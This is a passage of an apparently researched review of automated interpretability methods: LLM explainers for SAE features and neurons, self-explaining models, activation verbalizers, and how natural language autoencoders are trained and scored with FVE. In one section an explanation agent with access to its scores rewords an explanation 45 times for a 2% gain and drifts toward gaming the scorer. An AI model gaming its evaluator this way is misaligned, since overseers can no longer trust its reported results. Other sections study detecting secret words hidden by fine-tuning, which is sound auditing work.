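| GPT-4o-mini | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than GPT-4o-mini on the first two metrics, but neither was clearly better than the other. Claude had the higher generative accuracy in all six layers, while GPT-5 had the higher input score in four layers and tied in one. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 300 features per layer, which would give an input score near 70% a standard error of roughly 2.6 points. Most of the input-score differences between the two models are close to that or smaller.

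In one layer of Gemma 2 27B, GPT-5's generative accuracy was lower than GPT-4o-mini's (35.3% compared with 37.6%). Neuronpedia has also used more than one explanation prompt. If the default explanations came from an older prompt, part of GPT-5's average lead over GPT-4o-mini is due to the prompt.

SAEExplainer is a model that He and colleagues trained for this task. It starts as an instruction-tuned version of the target model and receives the feature's direction as a vector, as an activation oracle would. (Whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself is a separate question.) He and colleagues first trained it to imitate Neuronpedia's default explanations. They then had it write several explanations $e$ of each feature, had another model write texts $t_1,\dots,t_W$ from each, and scored the explanation by the strongest activation that any of the texts produced:

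$$s(e) = \max_{t \in \{t_1,\dots,t_W\}} a_t$$

Two rounds of preference training then taught the explainer to favour explanations with high scores over plausible ones with lower scores.

For one Gemma feature, the Neuronpedia explanation was about code and web development, and a text written from it didn't activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's explanation named the Dart programming language and several of its libraries, and a text written from it produced an activation of 135.54, above the recorded maximum of 80.589.

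As in Transluce's work, the explainer learned from GPT-4o-mini and then outscored it, helped by repeated attempts and feedback from the target. But the training reward is close to generative accuracy, so the lead on that metric was partly expected. The leads over GPT-5 on the other two metrics, about 3 and 5 points, are better evidence of a general improvement.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B by having each model score the other's explanations. Scores are AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks an active passage above an inactive one, so 0.5 is chance. On random features, scores were always slightly higher, by 0.005 to 0.04, when Qwen explained and Mistral scored than the reverse. This may be because Qwen writes better explanations or because Mistral is better at scoring them.

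The paper also tested the 100 features whose removal damaged the target model most. In one setting with GPT-2, explanations of these features scored 0.470 when Qwen wrote them and 0.665 when Mistral did. On random features in the same setting, Qwen's explanations scored 0.727 and Mistral's 0.715. So a ranking of the two pairings on random features wouldn't hold for the features that matter most to the target model.

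None of these studies compares current GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models while keeping the features, prompt and scorer fixed. He et al. come closest, with two models from 2025. Their results suggest that replacing a small explainer with a strong one improves explanations a lot, while switching between strong ones helps much less.

### Prompts for different types of feature

A poor prompt can produce a bad explanation even when the model could have written a good one. One of Neuronpedia's prompts tells the explainer to look first at the most active token in each passage, and to answer with that token if it is always the same. One feature of Gemma 3 27B is active on the slash in "coffee/tea". With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite explained the feature as "or", which scored 0.45 on a fuzzing test where chance is 0.5. When the same model also received the neighbouring tokens, it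 wrote "coffee or tea", which scored 0.9.

The better explanation came from a method that sorts features before passing them to the explainer. For each feature, a small embedding model compares possible sources of a pattern, such as the active token alone, the token after it, a longer stretch of text, or the words the feature promotes. The explainer then receives only the most coherent source, with a short generic prompt.

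This method gave higher average fuzzing scores across 500 features than either of two standard prompts. The lead over the better prompt was small, but it held for all nine embedding models tried. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote and scored all the explanations, so the gain must have come from the prompt and the choice of examples.

The sorting can also go wrong. Another feature is active in passages about big O notation, which computer scientists use to describe how an algorithm's running time grows. The method passed on only the letter "O", and the explainer concluded that the feature was about exclamations of surprise or uncertainty.

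### Agents that test their explanations

Unlike an explainer that sees only a fixed set of passages, an agent can check its guesses. It is a language model that uses tools over many steps, so it can write new texts, run the target model on them and revise its explanation. Researchers have built several such systems since 2025, but have often tested them on a small scale. For example, *SAGE* (2025) evaluated its agent on ten random features per layer. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to explain polysemantic neurons. It splits the texts that activate a neuron into groups so that each concept gets its own explanation.

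In a project from the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent's explanations with ordinary one-shot explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's software library. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored the explanations for both methods, so any difference comes from the procedure.

They began by checking Delphi's explanations of the first 50 features in one SAE for Gemma 2 2B. By their criteria, 19 of the 50 failed:

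| Problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | a long list of tokens that misses a pattern at paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | a feature that anticipates a next word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for times and dates in event announcements |

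A stronger model might fix the last two types of failure. The other two depend more on what the explainer is shown. Delphi doesn't show the explainer which words a feature promotes, so the explainer has little chance of describing the feature's effect.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports the same problem in Transluce's database. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely after a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and after one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The database's explanation of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

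Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent tools for each type of failure. It could look up the words a feature promotes, sample weaker activations, and amplify the feature while the target model was writing. It could also test a hypothesis with texts that should activate the feature, texts that shouldn't, and pairs that differ only in the relevant detail. In one case, sentences about music videos showed that a feature responded to recorded evidence rather than the word "video".

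The agent did fix some of the failures. Delphi had explained one feature as the preposition "on", and the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns related to television. But its average scores were no higher. On 27 features, the results were:

| Writer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
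| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

(In their summary, Parkhamchuk and Payne compare 58% for the humans with 82% and 84% for the agent and Delphi. The first number is a detection score and the other two are averages over three metrics, so the real gap is smaller.)

The agent's behaviour was part of the problem. It had access to the scores, and on one feature it reworded its explanation 45 times to gain 2%, without investigating further. Sometimes it found the right explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. It rarely used the amplification tool, because describing a feature's output doesn't raise detection or fuzzing scores.

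The human experts' low scores are harder to accept as a measure of quality. The experts could test prompts and amplify features, and they wrote their explanations to meet the criteria from the first part of the study. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Few random passages contain "thus far" or "to date", so including them should have barely lowered the score. Haiku 4.5 probably had trouble applying the longer explanation.

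Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest, on evidence they call weak, that all three methods may be close to the highest scores the features allow. In their data, the best scores averaged 91.6% for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activations, and 76.7% for features where every token accounted for less than a tenth.

However, a ceiling of this kind can't explain why the humans scored so far below the other two on the same features. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both Delphi and the agent. Selecting among attempts also raised scores in Transluce's study. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't consider this a success, because they think every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the scorer.

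### Goodfire's explanations of neurons

The most optimistic recent results come from Goodfire, an AI interpretability company. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on OpenAI's neuron study, argued there in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, and that with modern AI tools he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

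The target model is the same, but the standard has changed, so better explainers may not account for the whole increase. OpenAI's simulation scores measured how precisely an explanation predicts a neuron's activations, and a neuron can have one main meaning even if its explanation doesn't predict them precisely. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi makes the same objection to comparing the 1.7% with Cammarata's estimate of about 90% for Qwen3-32B, which is also a different target model.

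Goodfire followed the essay with a more formal evaluation in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. A judge model then used the descriptions in three tests:

- **Detection:** The judge predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
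- **Simulation:** The judge predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers switched the neuron off and put the predicted values in its place, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
- **Synthesis:** The judge wrote texts from the descriptions, and these activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative, because it measures whether the predictions are good enough for the target model to use. It resembles OpenAI's ablation scoring, except that Tigges and colleagues compare the recovery with the maximum possible. The result applies only when the neuron is highly active, in roughly the top or bottom 3% of its activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that neurons have most of their influence in this range and that weaker activations are harder to describe.

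Goodfire's detection result of 95% is far above the 0.53 that Paulo and colleagues' explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored, but a better explainer model can't be the only reason. Random text is an easy alternative to reject, and the target model is different too. Goodfire's agents also had much more to work with than a list of passages. They could run experiments, and the researchers traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output.

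Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that descriptions of single neurons can ever guarantee a complete picture. He told Hindustan Times that a neuron with a harmless meaning could still be part of a dangerous plan when it is active alongside another.

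## Does a model explain its own activations better than another model does?

Most of the explainers compared so far read passages of text, so how closely they are related to the target model hardly matters. It matters more for an explainer that receives a vector, because the numbers in an activation only have meaning within the model that computed them. A copy of that model already works with such vectors, while any other model has to learn to interpret them.

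In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis that a model trained to explain its own computations will explain them more accurately than another model given the same training. They call this hypothesis *privileged access*. "Its own" is slightly loose, because the explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the target model, which stays fixed.

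### Explaining the features of Llama 3.1 8B

The target was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The training data paired SAE directions from its layers with Neuronpedia's descriptions of them. The explainer learns to output the description in response to a question about what a vector means at a given layer. The vector replaces the embedding of one token in the prompt. If an explainer takes vectors of a different size, a learned matrix converts them.

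Li and colleagues tested the explainers on 1,550 SAE features that weren't in the training data. They also tested the explainers on full activations from web text and on differences between the activations for two prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The training data included no vectors of either of these two kinds.

A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how similar each explanation of an SAE feature was to Neuronpedia's. For all three kinds of vector, a scorer also predicted the vector's activity from the explanation, as in simulation scoring. The "activity" of a vector $v$ on a token is the dot product $\langle h, v\rangle$ with that token's activation $h$. All scores below are multiplied by 100, with standard errors of about 1 or less:

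| Explainer | Judge, SAE features | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, full activations | Simulation, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random conversion | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
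| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned conversion | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained target (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia's descriptions | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The nearest-feature baseline copies the description of the most similar training feature. SelfIE, a method related to Patchscopes, inserts the vector into a prompt that asks for the meaning of a word. Its scores are somewhat inflated because they use the best of five insertion strengths for each vector.

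The trained copy of the target beat both baselines on every measure. Its simulation score was even higher than that of the Neuronpedia descriptions it was trained on. Li and colleagues examined 100 of its explanations with the lowest judge score and found that only about 27% were clear explainer errors, while in 43.5% the Neuronpedia description was poor. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than". Neuronpedia described it as technical terms about computation, while the explainer described it as comparisons and contrasts. The judge score therefore partly measures how well an explainer imitates flawed labels, so the simulation scores are a better basis for comparison.

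Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, did as well as the target, so the advantage extends to closely related models.

The less closely related models were only a few points behind on SAE features but much further behind on full activations, where both Qwen and the 70B Llama scored lower than the untrained target. They had learned to describe the type of vector they were trained on, but much of this ability didn't carry over to full activations.

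The results supported the hypothesis less when Gemma 2 9B was the target. The judge gave Gemma's explanations of its own activations 43.5 and Llama 3.1 8B's explanations of them 34.5, but Gemma's instruction-tuned version scored 57.1. The benefit of instruction tuning evidently outweighed the slight mismatch between the tuned model and the target.

### What could cause the advantage

The simplest explanation is a shared representation: a direction that stands for a concept in the target stands for much the same concept in a copy. The two 70B rows in the table test this. The 70B model's vectors have 8,192 numbers and the target's have 4,096, so the explainer needs a conversion matrix $\Pi_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. In one version, Li and colleagues started this matrix from random values and trained it along with the explainer. In the other, they first aligned the two models on web text by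 running both on the same tokens and minimising

$$\lVert h^{\text{explainer}}_{\ell,t} - \Pi_\ell\, h^{\text{target}}_{\ell,t} \rVert_2$$

Starting from the aligned matrix raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. On SAE features, the simulation score rose from 39.5 to 45.2, level with that of the target's copy. The 70B model could evidently describe these features once it had a usable conversion.

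The random version may have been unusually weak, though. Li and colleagues trained the 70B explainer with LoRA, which learns a small, low-rank correction to each weight matrix. They trained the conversion matrix the same way, so it stayed mostly random. Qwen's conversion matrix also started from random values, and the study has no aligned version of it, so the table probably understates how well Qwen could explain Llama.

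A shared vocabulary could also help, since splitting text into the same tokens as the target may make it easier for an explainer to connect vectors with words. But it isn't enough by itself, because the 70B Llama with a random conversion did worse than Qwen, even though the Llama model uses the target's tokens and Qwen doesn't. No experiment in the study changes only the vocabulary, so sharing one may still help.

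The target's copy could also just be easier to train. With 1,024 training features per layer (0.8% of the total), the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. One would expect this if Qwen had to use much of its training data to learn the conversion. If so, the copy is easier to train because it shares the target's representation, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations. It's also unclear whether Qwen would match the copy with more data or a better conversion.

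Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the results of experiments on the target. In *activation patching*, the researchers replace some of the target's activations with those from another prompt, and the explainer predicts whether and how the next word changes. In the hint task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts the answer without the hint. The percentages of exactly correct predictions were:

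| Target | Task | Qwen3-8B as explainer | Llama 3.1 8B as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Patching | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Patching | 41.7 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Hint | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hint | 56.7 | 63.8 |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model does, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. This is the study's clearest evidence of a self-advantage, but it is weak evidence about how well models read activations. The hint task doesn't give the explainer an activation. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen without the activation in the patching task, it still got 59.9% right, more than Llama got with the activation. A copy of the target can often answer such questions by working out what it would do itself.

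### SAEVerbalizer and adapters between models

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to explain SAE features of the original models. Like an activation oracle, the method adds a direction $v$ to the explainer's own vectors. It does this at the layer the SAE was trained on and, by default, scales $v$ to a fifth of the vectors' average length. Training changes only the layers above this one, so $v$ is added in the space where it was originally defined. The method therefore relies on a shared representation by design.

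The main score is *reference agreement*, the share of features for which a judge finds that the new explanation agrees with Neuronpedia's. Meng and colleagues had already filtered out features with poor descriptions. With 12,000 training examples, agreement on 1,000 unseen features was 19.6% for the 1B model, 32.9% for the 4B model and 48.1% for the 27B model. These results use SAEs from about a quarter to a third of the way through each model. With 48,000 examples, the 27B model reached 52.3%.

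Much of this ability came from only 1,500 training examples, which raised the 27B model's agreement with Neuronpedia from 1.6% of the features to 36.4%. Without further training, the same explainer reached 64.4% agreement on a different SAE for the same layer, with 65,000 directions instead of 262,000, so it hadn't just learned the directions of one SAE. When Meng and colleagues injected a direction for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, the explainer wrote "love of coffee".

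Agreement was lower for later layers, falling to 24.5% at layer 53 of the 27B model with 12,000 examples. This may be because fewer layers remain to turn the vector into words. But each layer also has its own SAE, and some SAEs may have features that are harder to describe.

An explanation that disagrees with Neuronpedia's isn't always wrong. One feature is consistently most active on the word "forever". Neuronpedia describes it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the explainer describes it as "forever".

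The increase with model size doesn't show that bigger models explain better, because each explainer described its own original model, so the target grew along with the explainer. To use the 27B explainer on the smaller models, Meng and colleagues trained an adapter, a linear map $A(x) = Wx + b$ from the small model's activations to the 27B model's activations on the same tokens. The adapter closely resembles the aligned conversion for the 70B Llama, and training it requires only ordinary text, with no descriptions. It turns a direction $v$ into $Wv$, since $A(h+v) - A(h) = Wv$.

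The table compares this with explainers trained directly on the small models' features. The "strict" columns use features that passed a stricter quality filter. The features in the last column also come from the start of the dictionary, which this type of SAE prioritises in training.

| Target | Explainer | Standard (1,000) | Strict (1,000) | Strict, early (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | itself | 17.6% | 14.7% | 35.5% |
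| Gemma 3 1B | 27B with adapter | 18.2% | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | itself | 37.6% | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B with adapter | 32.8% | 32.1% | 49.0% |

The 27B explainer did slightly better on the 1B model's features, by margins that could be sampling error, and clearly worse on the 4B model's. Meng and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Still, the results resemble those for the 70B Llama. With a good conversion, a much larger model can come close to a copy of the target but doesn't clearly beat it. Losses in the conversion may roughly cancel the benefit of the extra size. Many of the 1B model's features may also be hard for any explainer to describe. Both studies aligned models from a single family, so neither shows how well an adapter would work between families such as Qwen and Gemma.

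### Using a verbalizer on a fine-tuned copy

Researchers often want to examine a fine-tuned model when an NLA exists only for the original. Training a new NLA for every version would take a lot of compute, so it matters how much a model can change before the original's NLA stops working on it.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. For each target, they used 20 copies fine-tuned to play *Taboo*, each with its own secret word. They measured the change in FVE, the reconstruction score, when the unchanged NLA explained a copy instead of the original. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

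$$\text{shift} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}\big(h_{\text{fine-tuned}},\, h_{\text{original}}\big)}{\sigma^2}$$

MSE is the mean squared error after scaling both activations to the same length, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original model's activations across neutral prompts. A shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved an activation about as much as activations typically vary across neutral prompts. The secret-word prompts in the table are designed to make the model reveal its word.

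| Target | Median shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Median shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | +0.091 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 | +0.045 | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 | +0.048 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.177 | −0.075 | 0.720 | −0.309 |

For Qwen and Gemma, the old NLAs worked about as well on the copies as on the originals. The gains look odd, since an NLA shouldn't get better when its target changes. They may arise because Blasi Núñez and colleagues always divide the error by the *original* model's variance. If a copy's activations vary less, its FVE can rise even if the explanations don't improve.

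The FVE of Llama's NLA dropped substantially on secret-word prompts, but it started higher and was still comparable to the original Qwen model's after the drop.

Four other light fine-tunes of Qwen, three trained on harmful advice and one on a more human tone, showed no significant change. But the original NLA was no longer usable on Qwen2.5-Coder, whose developers had continued pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

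Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring the shift as a quick check before reusing an NLA. The shift is a rough guide at best. Across individual activations, larger shifts were associated with a clear loss of FVE for Llama, a slight loss for Gemma and no loss for Qwen, so a threshold that works for one model may be wrong for another.

A good reconstruction score also doesn't guarantee that the explanations mention what fine-tuning changed. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, an overlapping team (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned twelve copies of the same four models, each with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as its secret word. They used the unchanged verbalizers to explain the activation at every token. The explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, depending on the copy.

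An explainer could produce such a word by guessing what the surrounding text is about. Torrielli and colleagues ruled this out by giving all three copies of a model the same prompts, none of which contained the words. At positions with identical text, explanations contained the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. In one example, all three Gemma 3 12B copies processed a question about "the secret word in this text", and at the same token the explanation included moon trivia for one copy, word associations for "ship" for another, and snow and ice vocabulary for the third. The verbalizer was not trained on any of these copies, so the difference must have come from their activations.

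Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the copy's on the same prompt and had the NLA explain the difference. The explanations named the secret word for most copies, although some hits were false. For Qwen, "book" also appeared in 40% of explanations for copies with other secret words. On copies not used in training, reinforcement learning on such differences raised the share of explanations that named the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

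The method was less successful when the change was broader than a single word. An AI agent used the explanations to guess what three copies of Qwen had learned from harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Its guesses averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 when it used an activation oracle and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The NLA's explanations usually began with the genre and format of the text and mentioned the subject of the advice only briefly, if at all, so the agent tended to mistake the format for the main finding.

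## How does a reconstruction score work?

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used fraction of variance explained (FVE) to check whether an NLA still worked on a fine-tuned copy of its target. This score is easy to get because an NLA learns by reconstructing activations, and FVE measures how well it does that. But FVE also depends on the target model, the layer and the text, so a higher value doesn't always mean a better NLA.

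### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take an activation $h$ from one layer of the target model and scale it to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size.

The AV is a fine-tuned copy of the whole target model. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector and a special token that marks the vector's place. The method replaces that token's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. The AV then generates an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.

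The AV is fairly sensitive to $\alpha$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a large value, roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the relevant layer. They suspect that a long vector passes through the AV's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. To choose the value, they trained the AV on correct summaries and, separately, on shuffled ones, then picked the $\alpha$ with the largest gap between the two final losses. If the AV couldn't use the activation, the correct summaries would be no easier to learn than the shuffled ones.

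The AR is a copy of the target that stops at the layer the activation came from, so it is smaller than the AV. For Llama 3.3 70B, kitft, in *NLA Models*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists an AV with 71 billion parameters and an AR with 47 billion. The AR reads $z$ in a prompt that presents it as a text to summarise. A learned affine map then converts the AR's own activation $x$ at the last token of the prompt into the prediction:

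$$\hat h = Wx + b$$

Šekrst and Geld explain that the AR needs this map because states like $x$ and $h$ lie in different regions of the same space. The vector $x$ is the state of a model that has just read a description, while $h$ is the state of a model partway through the original text.

Training compares $\hat h$ with $h$ by squared distance. If both vectors have length 1, this distance depends only on the cosine of the angle between them:

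$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\,h\cdot\hat h = 2\,(1-\cos(h,\hat h))$$

The error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 2 for a vector at a right angle to the activation, and 4 for one that points the opposite way. Some papers scale the vectors to length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries, and average the error over the entries. This gives the same numbers.

### Why training starts with summaries

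The training objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations became garbled while FVE went up, so the AR can evidently learn to decode text that a person can't.

For the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off texts at random points and took the activation of the last token. They trained the AV to produce Opus 4.5's summary of the text from this activation, and the AR to predict the activation from the summary.

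One text described a purge at the Korean court in 1519 and broke off at "Annals of the Jos". Opus 4.5's summary noted that the style was that of a formal historical chronicle, that an account of a cabinet meeting was about to follow, and that the name "Joseon Dynasty" had to be completed first. So the AV learns from the start to write about genre, structure and the next few words, and NLA explanations still do this at the end of training.

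### Rewarding the AV and correcting the AR

After the warm start, the summaries are no longer necessary. Each training step takes a batch of activations and has the AV write several explanations of each one. The reward for an explanation is the negative of its reconstruction error:

$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

Ordinary gradient descent can't pass this error back to the AV, because the AV's output is a sequence of sampled words. Training therefore uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely. For the open models, the algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares explanations of the same activation with each other.

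Suppose the AV writes three explanations and the reconstructions have cosine similarities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.84 with the activation. The rewards are −0.60, −0.40 and −0.32, with a mean of −0.44. The first explanation is 0.16 below the mean, so training makes it less likely. The others are 0.04 and 0.12 above the mean, so training makes them more likely. GRPO also divides these differences by their spread. Each explanation gets a single reward, so training reinforces every sentence of a successful explanation, including any that didn't help the AR.

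A penalty keeps the AV close to the way it wrote after the warm start. Written out, the AV maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(h,z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{AV}\,\|\,\mathrm{AV}_{\text{warm}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the AV's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the warm-started version, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, the AV could gradually drift into wording that only the AR can decode.

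Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also apply a logarithm to the reward. They introduced it because Gemma 3 27B occasionally produces activations that are much longer than usual, with very large errors. Scaling every activation to length 1 has since removed that problem. In informal tests, training without the logarithm was slower but produced better-written, more coherent explanations at the same FVE. Two NLAs with equal scores can therefore differ in how easy their explanations are to read.

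In this step, the AR trains by ordinary regression, adjusting its parameters so that its predictions from the AV's new explanations move closer to the true activations. Both models update on the same batch, but the AV's reward treats the AR as fixed. FVE measures how well the two models perform together, so it can rise because the explanations contain more information or because the AR has become better at using what they already contained.

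Chalnev (2026) independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. The term "cycle consistent" comes from translation, where translating a sentence into another language and back should roughly recover the original. Chalnev trained both halves on activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The warm start used about 50,000 examples from Pan and colleagues' question-answering data and a task of predicting nearby tokens. Chalnev then trained for 4,000 steps of GRPO, sampling four descriptions per activation, with the cosine as the reward and a penalty for moving away from the original Qwen model.

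Chalnev's descriptions are at most 128 tokens long, and most of them are guesses about the surrounding text. In one example, Alice gives apples to Bob in the original text, but Sarah gives away marbles in the description. Chalnev expects the starting point of training to matter a lot, because if the first model begins by guessing the original text, the second learns to reconstruct activations from guesses, and further training reinforces the guessing.

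### From squared error to FVE

A squared error of 0.2 is hard to judge without knowing how much the activations vary. FVE divides the error by that variation:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation over a body of text. The denominator is the error of a system that ignores the explanation and always predicts $\bar h$. Such a system has an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

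Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a typical FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 for their finished NLAs. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps adds about as much as going from 10 to 100.

Other figures come from the pages for released NLAs. *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* and *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av* describe two of the NLAs that Anthropic's researchers trained for open models. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the Hugging Face user ceselder, describes an NLA trained with other software.

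| Target | Layer | FVE before reinforcement learning | Final FVE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | two-thirds of the way through | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | 0.38 | 0.71 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | – | 0.763 | *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | – | 0.752 | *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* |
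| Qwen3.6-27B | 42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | ceselder |

It is tempting to read the fourth column as a ranking, but the denominator can be very different for different models. If every activation has length 1, the variance depends only on the length of the mean activation:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2 = 1-\lVert\bar h\rVert^2$$

The mean activation is long when the activations point in similar directions, and short when they are spread out. Suppose an NLA reconstructs activations with a cosine of 0.9, which makes the squared error 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If the target's mean activation has length 0.6, the variance is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.64 ≈ 0.69. If the mean has length 0.8, the variance is 0.36, and FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.36 ≈ 0.44, even though the reconstructions are just as close to the activations. To reach 0.69 for the second target, the NLA would need a cosine of about 0.94.

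The lower score is defensible, because a cosine of 0.9 is easier to reach when activations are all alike, and FVE takes this into account. But an explanation doesn't need to mention what all activations share, and what remains may be harder to put into words for one target than for another. In that case, a lower FVE doesn't mean that the AV is worse.

The reported results don't show how much of a difference in FVE between two target models comes from the NLA. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that FVE increased with the size of the target model across the four NLAs released for open models. But the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's smallest line of models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained these three NLAs for different numbers of steps and with different amounts of compute, and warn against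 treating their FVE curves as a controlled comparison.

The zero point can also shift. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rescale the reconstruction to full length before computing the error, so an AR that always outputs the direction of the mean scores slightly below 0. In the two examples above, it would score −0.25 and −0.11.

### Cosine corrected for chance

Some papers report a cosine instead of FVE. A plain cosine can be high even if the explanation contributed nothing, because two unrelated activations from the same model often point in similar directions. If the activations have length 1 and their mean has length 0.6, two of them chosen at random have an average cosine of 0.6² = 0.36. With a mean of length 0.8, the average is 0.64.

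The usual correction subtracts this floor and rescales the result:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(h,\hat h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

A score of 1 is still a perfect reconstruction, while 0 now means that the reconstruction is no closer to its own activation than to someone else's. The next table applies this formula and FVE to the same invented cases, assuming that the reconstructions have the same mean as the activations:

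| Cosine | Length of mean activation | Squared error | Variance | FVE | Cosine corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
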